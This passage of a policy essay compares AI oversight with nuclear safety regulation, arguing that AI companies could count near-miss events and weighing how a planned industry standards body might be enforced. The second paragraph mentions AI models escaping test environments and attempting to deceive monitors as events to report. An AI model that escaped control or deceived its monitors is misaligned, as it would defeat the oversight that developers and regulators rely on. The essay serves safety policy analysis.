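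The worst harms from AI would also be too rare to count. Suppose each of ten developers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a new standard halves that chance. The expected wait for a catastrophe would rise from about 100 years to 200, and nobody could tell from the number of catastrophes whether the standard had worked. The nuclear industry had the same problem with meltdowns, so it counted less serious events, such as unplanned shutdowns and failures of safety equipment.

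AI companies could do the same with escapes from test environments, attempts to deceive monitors, and safeguards that users got around. They would have to report events that did no harm, which the American state laws mostly do not require. It also takes time to learn which small events predict large ones. Reactor engineers had decades of operating records and a good physical understanding of how a core melts, whereas AI researchers have neither for a model that escapes its developer's control.

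The sanctions that back INPO would be its hardest feature to copy without a government. Like INPO, the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have few members and technical expertise. As reported so far, it would have neither a compulsory insurer nor a regulator that could shut down a member's operations. In that respect it would start out closer to Responsible Care in 1989. The European AI Office can order a model off the market, so a private inspection body in Europe could rely on that power much as INPO relied on the NRC's, provided that its inspectors were willing to tell the office what they found.
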